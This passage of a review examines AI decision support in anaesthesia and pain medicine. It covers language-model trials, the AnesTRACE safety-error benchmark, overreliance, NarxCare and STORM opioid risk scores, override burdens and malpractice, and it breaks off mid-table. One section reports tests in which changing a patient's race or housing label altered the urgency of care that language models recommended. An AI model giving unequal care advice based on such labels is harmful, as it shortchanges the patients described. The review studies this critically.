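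A later randomised crossover trial did let physicians use PEACH, but its main result concerned documentation time. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial found no significant time saving overall in 272 encounters with 14 physicians. Some groups, including more experienced physicians, did save time. The analysis moved 26 encounters in which physicians had PEACH available but didn't use it into the comparison group, which weakens the protection randomisation gives against bias.

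Better evidence on judgement comes from general medicine, though the models tested are now old. Barone and colleagues describe two randomised trials of GPT-4. In one, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, and those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with ordinary resources. In the other, 92 physicians planned treatment, and GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. A physician can spare two minutes in a pain clinic but not during a sudden fall in blood pressure.

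Physicians also influence the advice they get, because a chatbot usually works from what someone types or pastes in. If a doctor doesn't mention that a patient takes empagliflozin, the chatbot can't give the right instruction, even with a perfect protocol. A doctor who describes only the findings that support a favoured plan may get that plan back with a confident explanation. PEACH had some protection against missing information. Users twice entered a heading with no patient details, and it asked for more.

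### Advice during the operation

Current models are much stronger than those in the GPT-4 trials. *AnesTRACE* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on anaesthesia decisions drawn from recorded operations. In the simpler test, a model received a written summary of the patient's state and proposed what to do. In the harder one, it managed a patient through several decision points, could request more information, and had to revise its plan as it received more of the record.

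The researchers counted a safety error when a response included a major or critical unsafe action, omission or delay. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the lowest error rates, at 3.4% for single decisions and 17.5% in the multi-step test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had rates of 9.4% and 24.3%. Specialised medical models did no better than general models of similar size, and often did worse.

At an error rate of 17.5% per decision, a patient who needed three such decisions would have a 44% chance of at least one serious error if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in difficult patients, which would lower that figure. It is unclear how an anaesthetist would score on the same test. The models' proposals also never changed what happened to the patient, so a model could not detect its own mistake from the patient's response.

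A model trained on anaesthetists' corrections did the marking. Its safety ratings correlated strongly with those of three anaesthetists in the multi-step test (0.80) but only moderately for single decisions (0.51), so the 3.4% figure is less certain than it looks.

Speed was also a problem. An anaesthetist working with the team set 30 seconds as the limit for useful advice in theatre. GPT-6 Astra's slowest responses in the multi-step test took 74 seconds or more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always answered within 15 seconds and scored nearly as well on quality, but its safety error rate was 19.2%. AI advice may therefore become fast enough for theatre before it is safe enough.

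On the same benchmark, one mid-sized model's safety error rate rose from 32.5% to 54.3% when Huang and colleagues stopped it from requesting further clinical details. A model may be similarly short of information when an anaesthetist types a one-line question during an operation.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Barone and colleagues define overreliance as a physician giving up a sound plan for a bad recommendation, and underreliance as keeping a bad plan when the recommendation would have corrected it. To apply these definitions, researchers have to know what the physician would have done without the recommendation.

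Suppose a physician's first plan is right in 70 of 100 cases, the software is right in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 14 cases only the physician is right, and in 24 only the software is. A physician who switches to the software's plan in half of each group gains 12 correct decisions and loses 7, for a total of 75. A second physician with the same first plans, but better at telling when the software is right, switches in 18 of the 24 cases and 3 of the 14. This physician reaches 85, which is better than either the software or the physician alone. The two physicians have nearly identical acceptance rates, with 19 and 21 switches.

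Training in AI does not prevent overreliance. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, published in 2026, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's help. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was correct. Some of this gap would have appeared even if the doctors had ignored the errors, because they would still have lacked correct advice on those three cases. The researchers could not tell how much, because nobody worked without advice.

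Explanations are usually proposed as a way to help physicians tell good AI advice from bad, but the results have been disappointing. Periop ORACLE displayed the main reasons for each prediction and found no clear benefit. In a 2023 experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. The software's suggestions changed the doses they chose, but adding an explanation had no further effect, and doctors who called the explanations useful were no more influenced by them than other doctors. The same year, Jabbour and colleagues gave American clinicians deliberately biased software for diagnosing acute breathing failure. It lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points without explanations and 9 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

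Showing clinicians how confident the software is would help if that confidence were accurate. Barone and colleagues cite an evaluation of four families of language models in which the models' stated confidence was generally too high. Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree worked better in some analyses, but a model can repeat the same mistake. Clinicians may also not want the extra detail. When the Periop ORACLE team designed its display, most users said that confidence intervals around the predicted risks would be overwhelming.

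In some tasks, experienced physicians seem less likely to be misled by wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using software that was set to give wrong advice in some cases. When the software was right, radiologists at every level were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. Experience made no clear difference in Nagendran's study of prescribing, perhaps because experts agree less on the right dose of a vasopressor than on how to read a scan. Experienced anaesthetists may also be quicker to dismiss good advice, but the mammogram study was not designed to detect this.

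Whether AI advice comes before or after a physician's own judgement may also matter. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that advice given first can shape how the physician reads the case, while advice given after a decision may have little effect, and offers this as an explanation for why treatment recommendations often fail to influence experts. Everett and colleagues tested both orders in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, who worked on diagnostic cases with a language model that also listed where it agreed and disagreed with them. Accuracy was about 85% when the model went first and 82% when the clinician did, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than clinicians using ordinary resources, who scored 75%. Listing the disagreements may have mattered more than the order.

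A preoperative clinic could test at little cost whether physicians estimate risk better when they see the AI's risk score before or after making their own estimate. It would show the score first for a random half of patients and second for the rest, and let physicians revise their estimates in both groups. The clinic would then compare the estimates with patients' outcomes at thirty days to see which order worked better. The same experiment is hardly possible with an alarm in theatre, because the anaesthetist can't write down an independent opinion while the patient's blood pressure is falling.

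## Whether pain care is different: opioid risk scores and treatment advice

Pain care is slower than anaesthesia, and physicians get less feedback on their decisions. The main outcome is the pain patients report, which may differ greatly between two people with identical scans.

In *Daring discourse*, published in *Regional Anesthesia and Pain Medicine*, Adams, Nelson and Narouze (2023) argued for and against the claim that AI would improve pain care. The case in favour was that software could identify patients whose acute pain will become chronic, find the relevant facts in overwhelming medical records, and steer prescribers towards safer opioid use. The case against was that AI had done well where data were plentiful and uniform, as with mammograms, whereas low back pain has many causes and scans often don't match the symptoms. Patients' own reports had also proved a better guide to their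 pain than machine-learning analysis of brain scans.

Parts of that debate are out of date. Sceptics thought AI was poorly equipped to construct treatment plans, but physicians have since made better plans with GPT-4 in a randomised trial using written cases. A language model can also be used to ask patients about their pain, unlike a program that reads scans. But a better model still can't observe pain directly or determine the goal of treatment.

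For the woman who still needs an opioid three months after her bowel operation, halving the dose might lower her risk of an overdose, but it might also raise her pain from four out of ten to six and stop her walking to the shops. A risk score from a model trained only on overdoses doesn't account for the added pain or lost mobility. A reviewer also can't judge her physician's decision by whether she overdoses. If her risk of an overdose this year is 1 in 200, ignoring the warning will look right 199 times out of 200, whether or not it was wise.

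A false alarm in theatre may lead to a small dose of vasopressor that wears off within minutes, whereas one in pain care may lead a doctor to refuse a prescription or a pharmacist to refuse to fill it. The resulting pain occurs at home, where no monitor records it.

### How NarxCare scores a patient

American states run monitoring programmes that keep databases of the opioids, sedatives and other controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. NarxCare, a product sold by Bamboo Health, turns those records into graphs and scores for prescribers and pharmacists. The company says that more than 20 states and five of the six largest pharmacy chains use it. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* gives a higher figure, 52 of 54 monitoring programmes, perhaps because Bamboo Health also runs the databases in many states that have not bought the scores.

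Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) describes two kinds of score. The first, called Narx Scores, are simple arithmetic with no learning from outcomes. There is one each for opioids ("narcotics"), sedatives and stimulants. The software counts a patient's prescribers, pharmacies, opioid dose, sedative dose and overlapping prescriptions over four periods, from the last 60 days to the last two years. It converts each count to a percentile among other patients and averages the four periods. For the opioid score, it then takes a weighted average in which opioid dose counts three times and overlaps count twice. The manual's example patient has averages of 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlaps:

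(77 + 61 + 3 × 84 + 0 + 2 × 57) ÷ 8 = 63

The software then puts the number of active opioid prescriptions on the end. This patient has two, so the score is 632.

A score of 632 is a ranking of 63 followed by a count of 2, though someone seeing it on a screen could easily take it for a measurement on a scale of a thousand. Because the ranking depends on other people, a patient whose dose has not changed for years could move up as doctors elsewhere in the state cut doses.

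The second kind is the Overdose Risk Score, or ORS, which runs from 000 to 999. Its developers used logistic regression, the method behind the Hypotension Prediction Index, to compare more than 5,000 people who had died of an unintentional overdose with about 500,000 patients who had not. The data came from one Midwestern state and covered 2013 to 2016. The model has ten inputs. The four with the largest weights are past treatment with medication for opioid use disorder, or opioid addiction (about 30%), the number of prescriptions the company considers high-risk (19%), being male (16%) and the number of pharmacies used (10%).

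Patients can do little about most of these factors. Seeking treatment for addiction raises a patient's score. Buprenorphine counts as a high-risk prescription even when a doctor prescribes it for pain, although many pain physicians choose it because it is less likely than other opioids to stop a patient breathing. The weight on sex is also puzzling, because the developers matched the two groups by age and sex, which should have left the model with little to learn from either.

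Prescribers see the ORS on a dial, with some of the contributing factors and a label of "below average", "average" or "above average". "Above average" means that the patient's score is above the 75th percentile for about three million people in a Mid-Atlantic state. A score of 000 can mean either that the risk is low or that the software lacked the data to calculate a score.

### How accurate the overdose score is

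The manual reports a precision, or positive predictive value, of 77% for the ORS in the state where the developers built it, but its other figures imply about 3%. Precision here is the share of flagged patients who died of an overdose. The manual gives a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 79%, and the data had about 100 survivors for each death. Among 100 people who died and 10,000 who survived, the score would therefore flag 71 who died and 2,100 who survived. The 77% would be correct only for a group in which half the people died.

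A score with 3% precision can still be useful if it ranks patients well. This one did in the first state, but it lost most of its ability to rank patients when Bamboo Health tested it on newer data from a second state.

| Overdose Risk Score | Odds ratio for overdose death, first state (2013–2016) | Odds ratio, second state (2017–2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 000–199 | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
| 200–299 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
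| 300–399 | 14.3 | 3.8 |
| 400–499 | 64.3 | 4.7 |
| 500 and above | 182 to 841, rising with the score | 4.8 |

In the second state, patients who scored above 200 had more risk than those who scored below it, but how far above made little difference. A prescriber who treated a 650 as far more alarming than a 250 would have been mistaken. The second dataset had only about 400 deaths, about 30 of them among patients scoring 500 or more, so the last figure is imprecise. Even so, its confidence interval (2.8 to 8.7) is far below 182. About 280 of the 400 deaths were among patients who scored below 400.

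The summary statistics for the second state are also hard to reconcile with the counts. A cut-off of 300 would flag 75% of the people who died, which matches the sensitivity given in the manual. But it would also flag 64% of the survivors, whereas the stated specificity of 73% implies 27%. The counts and the statistics could both be correct if the scores of those who died were clustered at the top of the 300s, or if the statistics came from a different mix of patients.

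The most likely reason for the decline is that overdoses changed. Illicit fentanyl, which doesn't appear in pharmacy records, has caused many of the later deaths. A model trained on deaths from 2013 to 2016 may have learned a pattern that has since weakened.

Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation*, tried to rebuild the model from its published description, using California's dispensing records and a national database of insurance claims. Their versions had precision between 0.01 and 0.32, far below the roughly 0.75 that Bamboo Health reports. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original may depend on undisclosed inputs or processing.

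A simpler explanation is that the rebuilt models predicted different outcomes from NarxCare, mainly because the records lacked overdose deaths. In the Californian data, the outcome was the start of treatment for opioid use disorder, which applied to about 1% of patients. In the claims data, it was opioid-related harm, which applied to about one in nine. A score with exactly the sensitivity and specificity that Bamboo Health claims would have a precision of about 3% in the first group and 30% in the second. The rebuilt models' low precision is therefore not evidence that they were worse than NarxCare, though it does confirm that nobody should expect 75% precision in a clinic.

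Another validation study, in Ohio and Indiana, compared Narx Scores with patients' answers to a questionnaire about substance use. Bamboo Health (2022) cites the study in support of the scores, and suggests that clinicians treat score thresholds as "calls-to-action" to look further into a patient's history. Agreement between the scores and the questionnaire was modest (kappa 0.35), and the false positive rate was 17%. Patients with more severe pain, and those who were disabled or retired, were among the most likely to have a high score without reporting a problem. This is a serious weakness in a pain clinic, where most patients fit that description.

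### When a score becomes a refusal

In *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) found no study of whether NarxCare helps patients. They also note that some clinicians already use dispensing records to justify refusing treatment or discharging a patient from the practice, and they expect NarxCare's scores to be used the same way. (Several of them work in the government office responsible for STORM, a model they compare favourably with NarxCare.) *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*, Anson's article for a patients' news site, reports that people with high scores may lose their prescriptions or their doctor. Nobody seems to know how often this happens. Refusals are hard to count because the record shows little more than a stopped prescription, and prescriptions can stop for good reasons.

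Bamboo Health replies in its *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* that the ORS "does not predict" whether anyone will die of an overdose, and that clinicians should never use it as the sole reason to give or withhold a drug. The company also says it discloses the inputs and weights, and that the scores do not factor in race, ethnicity, insurance or payment method.

The point about disclosure is partly fair, since anyone can check the manual's arithmetic, but the claim about prediction is much less convincing. The company tests the score by how well it separates people who died from people who did not, and a busy prescriber who sees "Overdose Risk Score" on the screen will read it as a prediction regardless of the small print.

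Leaving out race and insurance doesn't make a score fair either. People without a regular doctor go to urgent care centres and emergency departments, and so end up with more prescribers and pharmacies. The manual gives this as an innocent explanation for one of its examples, a man with back pain who saw 17 prescribers in a year. Serious illness can have the same effect. In earlier research, about a fifth of the patients who met a common definition of "doctor shopping" had cancer.

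Prescribers' comments on another tool suggest how a score meant as a prompt can become a reason not to prescribe. *Design and development of a machine-learning-driven opioid overdose risk prediction tool* quotes clinicians who saw an overdose model built for primary care. One trusted it more after learning that it used 118 data items: "Something in me says more is better." Another doubted that the predictors would change anything they did. A third thought the predictors might come up in explaining "why I am not prescribing for them", which is close to the use that Bamboo Health warns against. These individual remarks can't show what most prescribers do.

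The physician's freedom to decline an AI recommendation also protects the patient less in pain care than in theatre. An anaesthetist's decision to dismiss an alarm is final. A pain physician may find a good explanation for a high risk score and write the prescription, but this does not settle the matter, because the pharmacist may see the same score without knowing the explanation.

### STORM and the compulsory review

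The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, has its own model, STORM. It uses the full medical record, including diagnoses of mental illness and addiction, emergency visits and previous overdoses, to estimate each patient's chance of an overdose or a suicide-related event in the next year. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, the model identified nearly twice as many of the patients who later came to harm as earlier methods had.

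STORM shows clinicians the estimate as a percentage, with a label from "low" to "very high". The same dashboard lists the patient's risk factors, the precautions that guidelines recommend and whether anyone has taken them. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* describes a score that is updated daily and a display that also covers pain treatments other than opioids. A prescriber can therefore use STORM to consider precautions and other treatments, not only to decide whether to refuse opioids.

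In March 2018 the VHA went further and required its hospitals to review the case of every patient in the "very high" group. A team with expertise in the common risk factors had to carry out and record the review, which included the patient's prescriptions and the precautions already in place. The group at first covered the top 1% of risk scores, meaning a predicted risk above about 17%. The VHA then widened it to the top 5%, a predicted risk above about 6%, and randomised its 140 medical centres to make the change in either February or August 2019. This is a stepped-wedge trial, in which every site eventually gets the new policy but the start date is assigned at random.

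The trial covered 44,042 patients between the two thresholds, whose label and right to a review depended on the date and the hospital.

| Outcome within about four months | Before the wider mandate | After it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case review | 4.2% | 29.8% | 5.1 (3.6 to 7.2) |
| Any recorded serious adverse event | 12.2% | 12.2% | No significant difference |
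| Death from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | 0.78 (0.65 to 0.94) |

The 22% reduction in the odds of death is the best result for any opioid risk tool, but it appears only after adjustment for calendar month, hospital and patient characteristics. The unadjusted death rates were nearly equal. A stepped-wedge trial needs this adjustment because more of the patients treated after the intervention began come from later months, but the result then depends on the statistical model. The researchers also added mortality as an outcome after the trial had begun.

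It is also unclear what prevented the deaths, because recorded overdoses, suicide-related events and accidents did not fall. Closer attention may have led staff to record more of these events, which would hide a real decrease. This would not affect the count of deaths, since the VHA records them all.

If there was a benefit, the score alone can't explain it, because clinicians could see the risk estimates on the dashboard both before and after the wider mandate. The mandate changed the label to "very high" and required a review. Patients then received, on average, one extra precaution for every two patients, such as naloxone, a drug test, a suicide safety plan or an earlier follow-up visit.

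The reviews probably can't explain the whole drop in deaths either. Applying the odds ratio to the death rate before the mandate gives about 14 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. But the mandate led to reviews for only about 256 more patients per 1,000, of whom about 17 would have died at the average rate. To explain the whole drop, the reviews would have had to prevent about 14 of those 17 deaths. Perhaps the teams chose the patients in most danger, or the new label made clinicians more careful even without a formal review. The true effect may also be smaller. The end of the confidence interval closest to no effect gives about four fewer deaths per 1,000, which is much more plausible.

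The trial also does not show how much the model contributed to choosing the patients. A hospital that reviewed everyone on a high opioid dose plus a sedative might have done as well, but no group in the trial tested that. The result supports using a team with time, expertise and other treatments to offer, but it is not evidence for giving a score to a lone prescriber, which is how most people encounter NarxCare.

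### Patients with newly diagnosed addiction

A second analysis of the same trial, by Auty and colleagues (2023), suggests the opposite. *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids*, by Rastegar, summarises the results for 28,251 veterans newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder. Overall, 1.4% of them died within 90 days. The odds of death were about 1.7 times as high at hospitals under the wider mandate (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.87). Among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but none after it, the odds were nearly six times those of the control group.

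Rastegar suggests that doctors may have stopped or reduced opioids too quickly, and that hospitals may have lacked the means to support these patients. That would fit the known danger that people who lose a prescription may turn to street drugs of unknown strength.

The analysis can't establish this. The researchers classified patients by hospital, so many in the "review" group may never have had a review. Reviews may also have led doctors to diagnose addiction they would otherwise have missed, in which case the two groups were different to begin with. The sixfold figure is even weaker, because its confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 18.6 and doctors may have stopped opioids in the patients who were already doing worst.

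Both findings can be true. A review might help patients who stay in care and get better precautions, but harm those whose doctors respond to the diagnosis by ending the prescription. A hospital that copies the policy should therefore track which patients stop receiving opioids after a review and what happens to those patients.

McElfresh and colleagues report that STORM predicts less well for veterans who are older, female or not white, and that the VHA had updated the model only once, with data from 2014 and 2015. Even if the mortality result is right, it might not apply to a private pain clinic, because veterans are mostly men and few American patients outside the VHA get all their care from one organisation.

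### How often prescribers decline opioid advice

Override rates for pain specialists appear to be scarce, but a primary care trial provides a figure for a simpler kind of advice. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing in Opioid-Naive Patients With Acute Noncancer Pain* reports a randomised trial in three American health systems, with 22,616 patients who had not recently been taking opioids. When a clinician ordered an opioid, the record system could display the prescribing guideline. Clinicians went ahead with the order in 394 of 447 instances (88.1%) and opened the list of alternatives in only 13.

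Clinicians appear to have rejected nearly all of this advice, but it came after they had decided to prescribe and had perhaps told the patient. Opioids were also rare in these clinics. Patients received one at 4.2% of visits in the control group, 3.6% where clinicians had to justify the order, 2.6% where they saw how their prescribing compared with that of colleagues, and 1.9% with both measures. The advice seems to have had more influence on whether clinicians started an order, which an override rate doesn't measure, than on whether they completed it.

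*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, 2026) describes the design of a trial that should soon provide figures for a machine-learning score. The trial randomised primary care practices in a large Pennsylvania-based health system to three arms: usual care, a quiet flag on the record of any patient with a high predicted risk of overdose, or the flag plus prompts. The prompts include a suggestion of naloxone and requests for a brief reason when the clinician starts an opioid, exceeds a daily dose equivalent to 50 mg of morphine, or combines an opioid with a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative). Clinicians can dismiss or postpone any prompt, and giving a written reason silences that prompt for three months.

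This is a sensible way to preserve a physician's freedom while asking for an explanation. Results from the main group of 798 patients are due by mid-2027. Comparing the flag alone with usual care will help to show whether a score changes prescribing when nobody has to respond to it, and comparing the two flagged arms will help to show what the prompts add. (One clinician who saw an early version of such a flag said they would not act on it, because the paperwork was "too involved".)

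The trial's main outcome is less satisfactory because a doctor could improve it by abruptly stopping a patient's opioid, whatever happened to the patient's pain. Each patient scores one point for having naloxone, one for a low opioid dose and one for not combining an opioid with a benzodiazepine, so a patient who receives no opioids automatically gets the last two points. The secondary outcomes include emergency visits and hospital stays, which might reveal some of the harm from stopping abruptly, but the trial is too small to detect a difference in overdoses and the protocol's outcomes don't include pain.

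A good individual risk score could replace blanket limits on opioid dose and supply, sparing low-risk patients from them. *Evaluating the validity and performance of a modifiable prediction model to predict new long-term opioid use in prescription drug monitoring programs* reports that the 2016 American guidelines led to such limits and to worries about untreated pain. The benefit would depend on prescribers treating pain more freely when a score is low, but trials so far have mostly looked for reductions in prescribing.

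### Language models and unequal treatment

A language model can recommend a whole plan for treating pain, but it may repeat the inequalities in the care described in its training data. Doctors in the United States have often given Black patients less pain relief than white patients with similar conditions.

In the journal *Pain*, Young and colleagues (2025) tested whether a patient's race or sex changed the opioid recommendations of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. They took 40 real cases of abdominal, back, head or musculoskeletal pain and rewrote each with every combination of several racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, making 480 versions. Neither race nor sex made a significant difference. Omar and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of nine models on emergency cases, not limited to pain. In that test, changing only the patient's description, for example to Black or homeless, did alter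 the urgency and type of care the models recommended.

Both experiments change only a label in each case, so they can detect bias triggered by the label but not bias carried by the wording of clinical notes. If a nurse has described one patient as "in agony" and another with the same injury as "requesting medication again", a model can treat them differently even if it isn't given their race. Recommendations can also be the same for every group and still be bad. The models in the first experiment are now well out of date, and neither experiment shows what physicians would do with the advice.

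*How large language models can augment perioperative medicine* (Gabriel, Mariano and colleagues, 2023), a companion to the debate in the same journal, proposed a more modest role in which language models would summarise long pain histories and find patients who might benefit from a specialist's attention before or after surgery. A physician can check a summary against the notes, and a mistaken referral leads to an unnecessary appointment. Gabriel and colleagues also worried about who else would use the technology, citing reports that an automated system at the insurer Cigna allowed 50 medical reviews every ten seconds. A patient's insurer may therefore have already accepted software advice that the physician is free to reject.

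### Advice on therapy, stimulators and doses

The most encouraging trial of treatment advice in chronic pain concerned cognitive behavioural therapy rather than drugs. This therapy teaches patients ways of coping with pain and staying active. Piette and colleagues (2022) studied 278 veterans with chronic back pain. One group had standard weekly telephone sessions with a therapist. For the other, software used each patient's step counts and daily reports to choose whether the next week's contact should be a full session, a short call or a recorded message from the therapist, and it adjusted its choices based on how patients responded.

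After three months, the software-guided group was doing no worse than the standard group. After six months, 37% of the software-guided group had a meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of the standard group, and the programme had used less than half as much of the therapists' time. The patients knew which treatment they were getting and reported their own results, so their expectations may have affected the findings. But the outcome matters to patients, and the software learned from it directly. A wrong choice meant that a patient got a short call in a week when they needed a long one, and the software could correct that the following week.

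This suggests that advice is safer to follow when the patient's response comes soon, can change the next decision and shows whether the treatment is achieving its purpose. These conditions seem to be a better guide than whether the advice is used in theatre or in clinic. Software that sets the length of a therapy session meets all three, while a score that warns of a rare overdose meets none.

Spinal cord stimulation falls between the two. A surgeon implants a device that sends small electrical pulses to the spinal cord to reduce pain. It is expensive and doesn't help everyone, so Adams and colleagues thought that software that could predict who would respond could transform care, and they called early studies promising. However, patients normally try a temporary stimulator for several days before deciding on a permanent one. A prediction is useful only if it adds to what doctors learn from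 that trial, for example by identifying people whose early relief will fade. If a clinic used a poor score to decide who gets the temporary device, some patients would be denied the trial, which is a better test than the score.

Developers have built models for pain after surgery that predict how much opioid a patient will use from a pump, who will need the hospital's pain team and who will still be taking opioids months later. Adams and colleagues cite one from over a decade ago that predicted the need for a pain consultation with 93% accuracy. As with the breathing score, that figure means little without knowing how many patients needed a consultation.

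Dose recommendations are based on records of how much opioid patients received, which depends on how much they needed, what staff offered and whether they felt able to ask. If a ward has been slow to treat older people's pain, a model trained on its records will predict low opioid use for them, and the prediction will look accurate as long as staff follow it. A nurse can find the error by asking the patient whether the dose was enough. Developers could also find it by training the model on the doses at which patients said their pain was under control.

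## What overriding costs the physician

A physician can usually accept a recommendation with a click or an injection. Declining one takes longer, because the physician has to work out why the advice is wrong and may have to document the reason. If the patient does badly, the physician also has to answer for the decision to the hospital, and perhaps to a court. This affects patients too, because a physician who finds declining too much trouble will accept some advice they should have declined.

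### Minutes spent checking

In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) calls the effort of confirming, acknowledging or rejecting AI advice "verification work". When software flags a patient as high-risk, the clinician may have to look up the data behind the flag, acknowledge the alert and record agreement or disagreement, even if the patient's condition was already obvious. Clinicians on wards and in intensive care can face dozens of such alerts per shift. Modi makes an argument about hospital management and did not measure how long this work takes.

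Modi cites a study by McDonald and colleagues in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more emotional exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. Clinicians with the most alerts may also have had the sickest patients, whose care is tiring in itself.

Hospitals often buy AI tools to save effort, but checking every output reduces the effort saved. The US agency AHRQ points out that clinicians may therefore review the output less carefully to get the promised benefit.

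*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) timed clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics as they assessed patients' risk of death or premature birth. Each of the 16 clinicians assessed ten patients, five with the software and five without. The software drew each patient's risk over time, listed the factors behind it and added a written recommendation. Twelve clinicians had usable recordings. The nine senior clinicians averaged 132 seconds per case with the software and 114 without it, while the three juniors averaged 75 seconds with it and 111 without. Both differences could be due to chance.

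The recordings also showed that senior clinicians inspected individual points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors did, and more often compared past trends with the patient's current state. Clinicians nonetheless rated the work as less demanding with the software (42 out of 100) than without it (47).

Eighteen extra seconds per patient would add six minutes to a clinic of 20 patients. The extra time would be worthwhile if the checking caught errors, and there is weak evidence that it did. Among eight clinicians at one hospital, the five seniors were right more often with the software (80% compared with 56%), while the three juniors were right less often (60% compared with 73%). These groups are too small to support firm conclusions about either change.

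### An anaesthetist's day of false alarms

In anaesthesia, recordings that Rellum and colleagues made in Amsterdam suggest that an anaesthetist would have reason to dismiss roughly four Hypotension Prediction Index alerts per operation. The 91 patients had 448 episodes of low blood pressure. The index's pop-up missed 1.1% of them, and 55.6% of its alerts were correct. If each episode it caught had one correct alert, there were about 797 alerts, of which 354 were false.

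| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| False pop-ups per operation | 3.9 | Calculated from measured figures |
| Operations per day | 2 | Assumed |
| Looking at the patient, the pressure wave and the sensor | 30 seconds | Assumed |
| Silencing the alert | 5 seconds | Assumed |
| Choosing and entering a reason | 15 seconds | Assumed |

On these figures, the anaesthetist spends about six and a half minutes a day on false alerts, including two minutes entering reasons. The version of the alert that sounds immediately would produce 11 false alerts per operation and raise the daily total to 18 minutes.

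Six minutes is bearable, but the index is only one of several devices. At one alarm every three minutes, the highest rate mentioned earlier, two three-hour operations would produce 120 alarms. Spending the same 50 seconds on each would take 100 minutes of the six hours. No anaesthetist could do that, so a hospital that wants reasons for overrides has to choose a few kinds of alert to ask about.

The total also doesn't show when the interruptions come. Fifteen seconds of typing is a minor interruption during a quiet hour of surgery, but it could be dangerous while the anaesthetist is placing a breathing tube, and alarms are most frequent at the start and end of the anaesthetic. The anaesthetist could enter the reasons after the operation, but by then it may be hard to remember why a particular alarm seemed false.

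A pain physician gets fewer alerts, but each takes longer. The Overdose Risk Score labels the top quarter of its reference population "above average". If a clinic's 16 patients resembled that population, four would have the label. Assuming it takes five minutes per labelled patient to read the dispensing history, question the patient and write a note, the physician would need 20 minutes. Patients in a pain clinic probably score higher than average, so the real figure would be larger. A careful prescriber would do much of this work anyway.

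### The "superhuman" burden

In 2025 the management researchers Shefali Patil and Christopher Myers and a surgeon published a viewpoint in *JAMA Health Forum* (summarised in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*) about the strain of deciding when to trust AI. Hospitals expect physicians to use AI to reduce errors, yet hold them responsible for knowing when to override it. Physicians can go wrong by relying on bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and often can't tell good advice from bad. Patil, Myers and their co-author call this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden".

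In Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025), Patil says that even the technology's creators can't fully explain it. Myers compares the physician to a pilot who has to design the aircraft while flying it.

The complaint about explanation seems to me the weaker part of the argument.

Nobody fully understands how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, but anaesthetists use them safely every day because they know the doses, the effects and what can go wrong. The main thing physicians lack with AI is that kind of track record. An anaesthetist who knew that an alarm was usually wrong in the first ten minutes after induction could work well with it without knowing how the model works.

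The viewpoint's remedies would help build such a record. It recommends that hospitals give physicians checklists and guidelines for judging AI output, collect data on patient outcomes, and tell physicians where the tool has worked well or badly. It also recommends simulator training, which anaesthesia departments already use. They could add a session in which the software gives plausible but wrong advice.

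Training may not be enough. The doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course still did worse when researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice. Feedback looks more promising in theatre, where a hospital could tell an anaesthetist that blood pressure did not drop after, say, 31 of the 40 alerts they left untreated last month. Feedback is much harder to give on rare events such as overdoses.

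Hospitals can also add to the strain. Modi reports that some track override rates on dashboards, and that some clinicians feel they must justify ignoring AI advice more than following it. Such physicians may follow advice to protect themselves, even when it has not persuaded them. The override rate is also a misleading measure, because most overrides can be correct even when the alarm is fairly accurate.

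### Negligence and the four cases

About 70% of anaesthesiologists in one study were concerned about legal responsibility, according to the review *Reshaping Anesthesia with Artificial Intelligence*. The usual claim against a physician is for negligence. The patient has to show that the physician owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused an injury.

The standard of care determines whether the physician met the duty. Courts once defined that standard mainly by what physicians customarily did. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that American and German courts now take a more flexible approach and ask what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances. In the United States, a lay jury commonly decides this after hearing experts hired by each side. German judges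 appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

The physician's legal position depends on whether the advice turned out to be right and whether the physician followed it.

| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | The patient usually does well and has no reason to sue | If the patient is injured, the court asks whether a reasonable physician would have accepted the advice |
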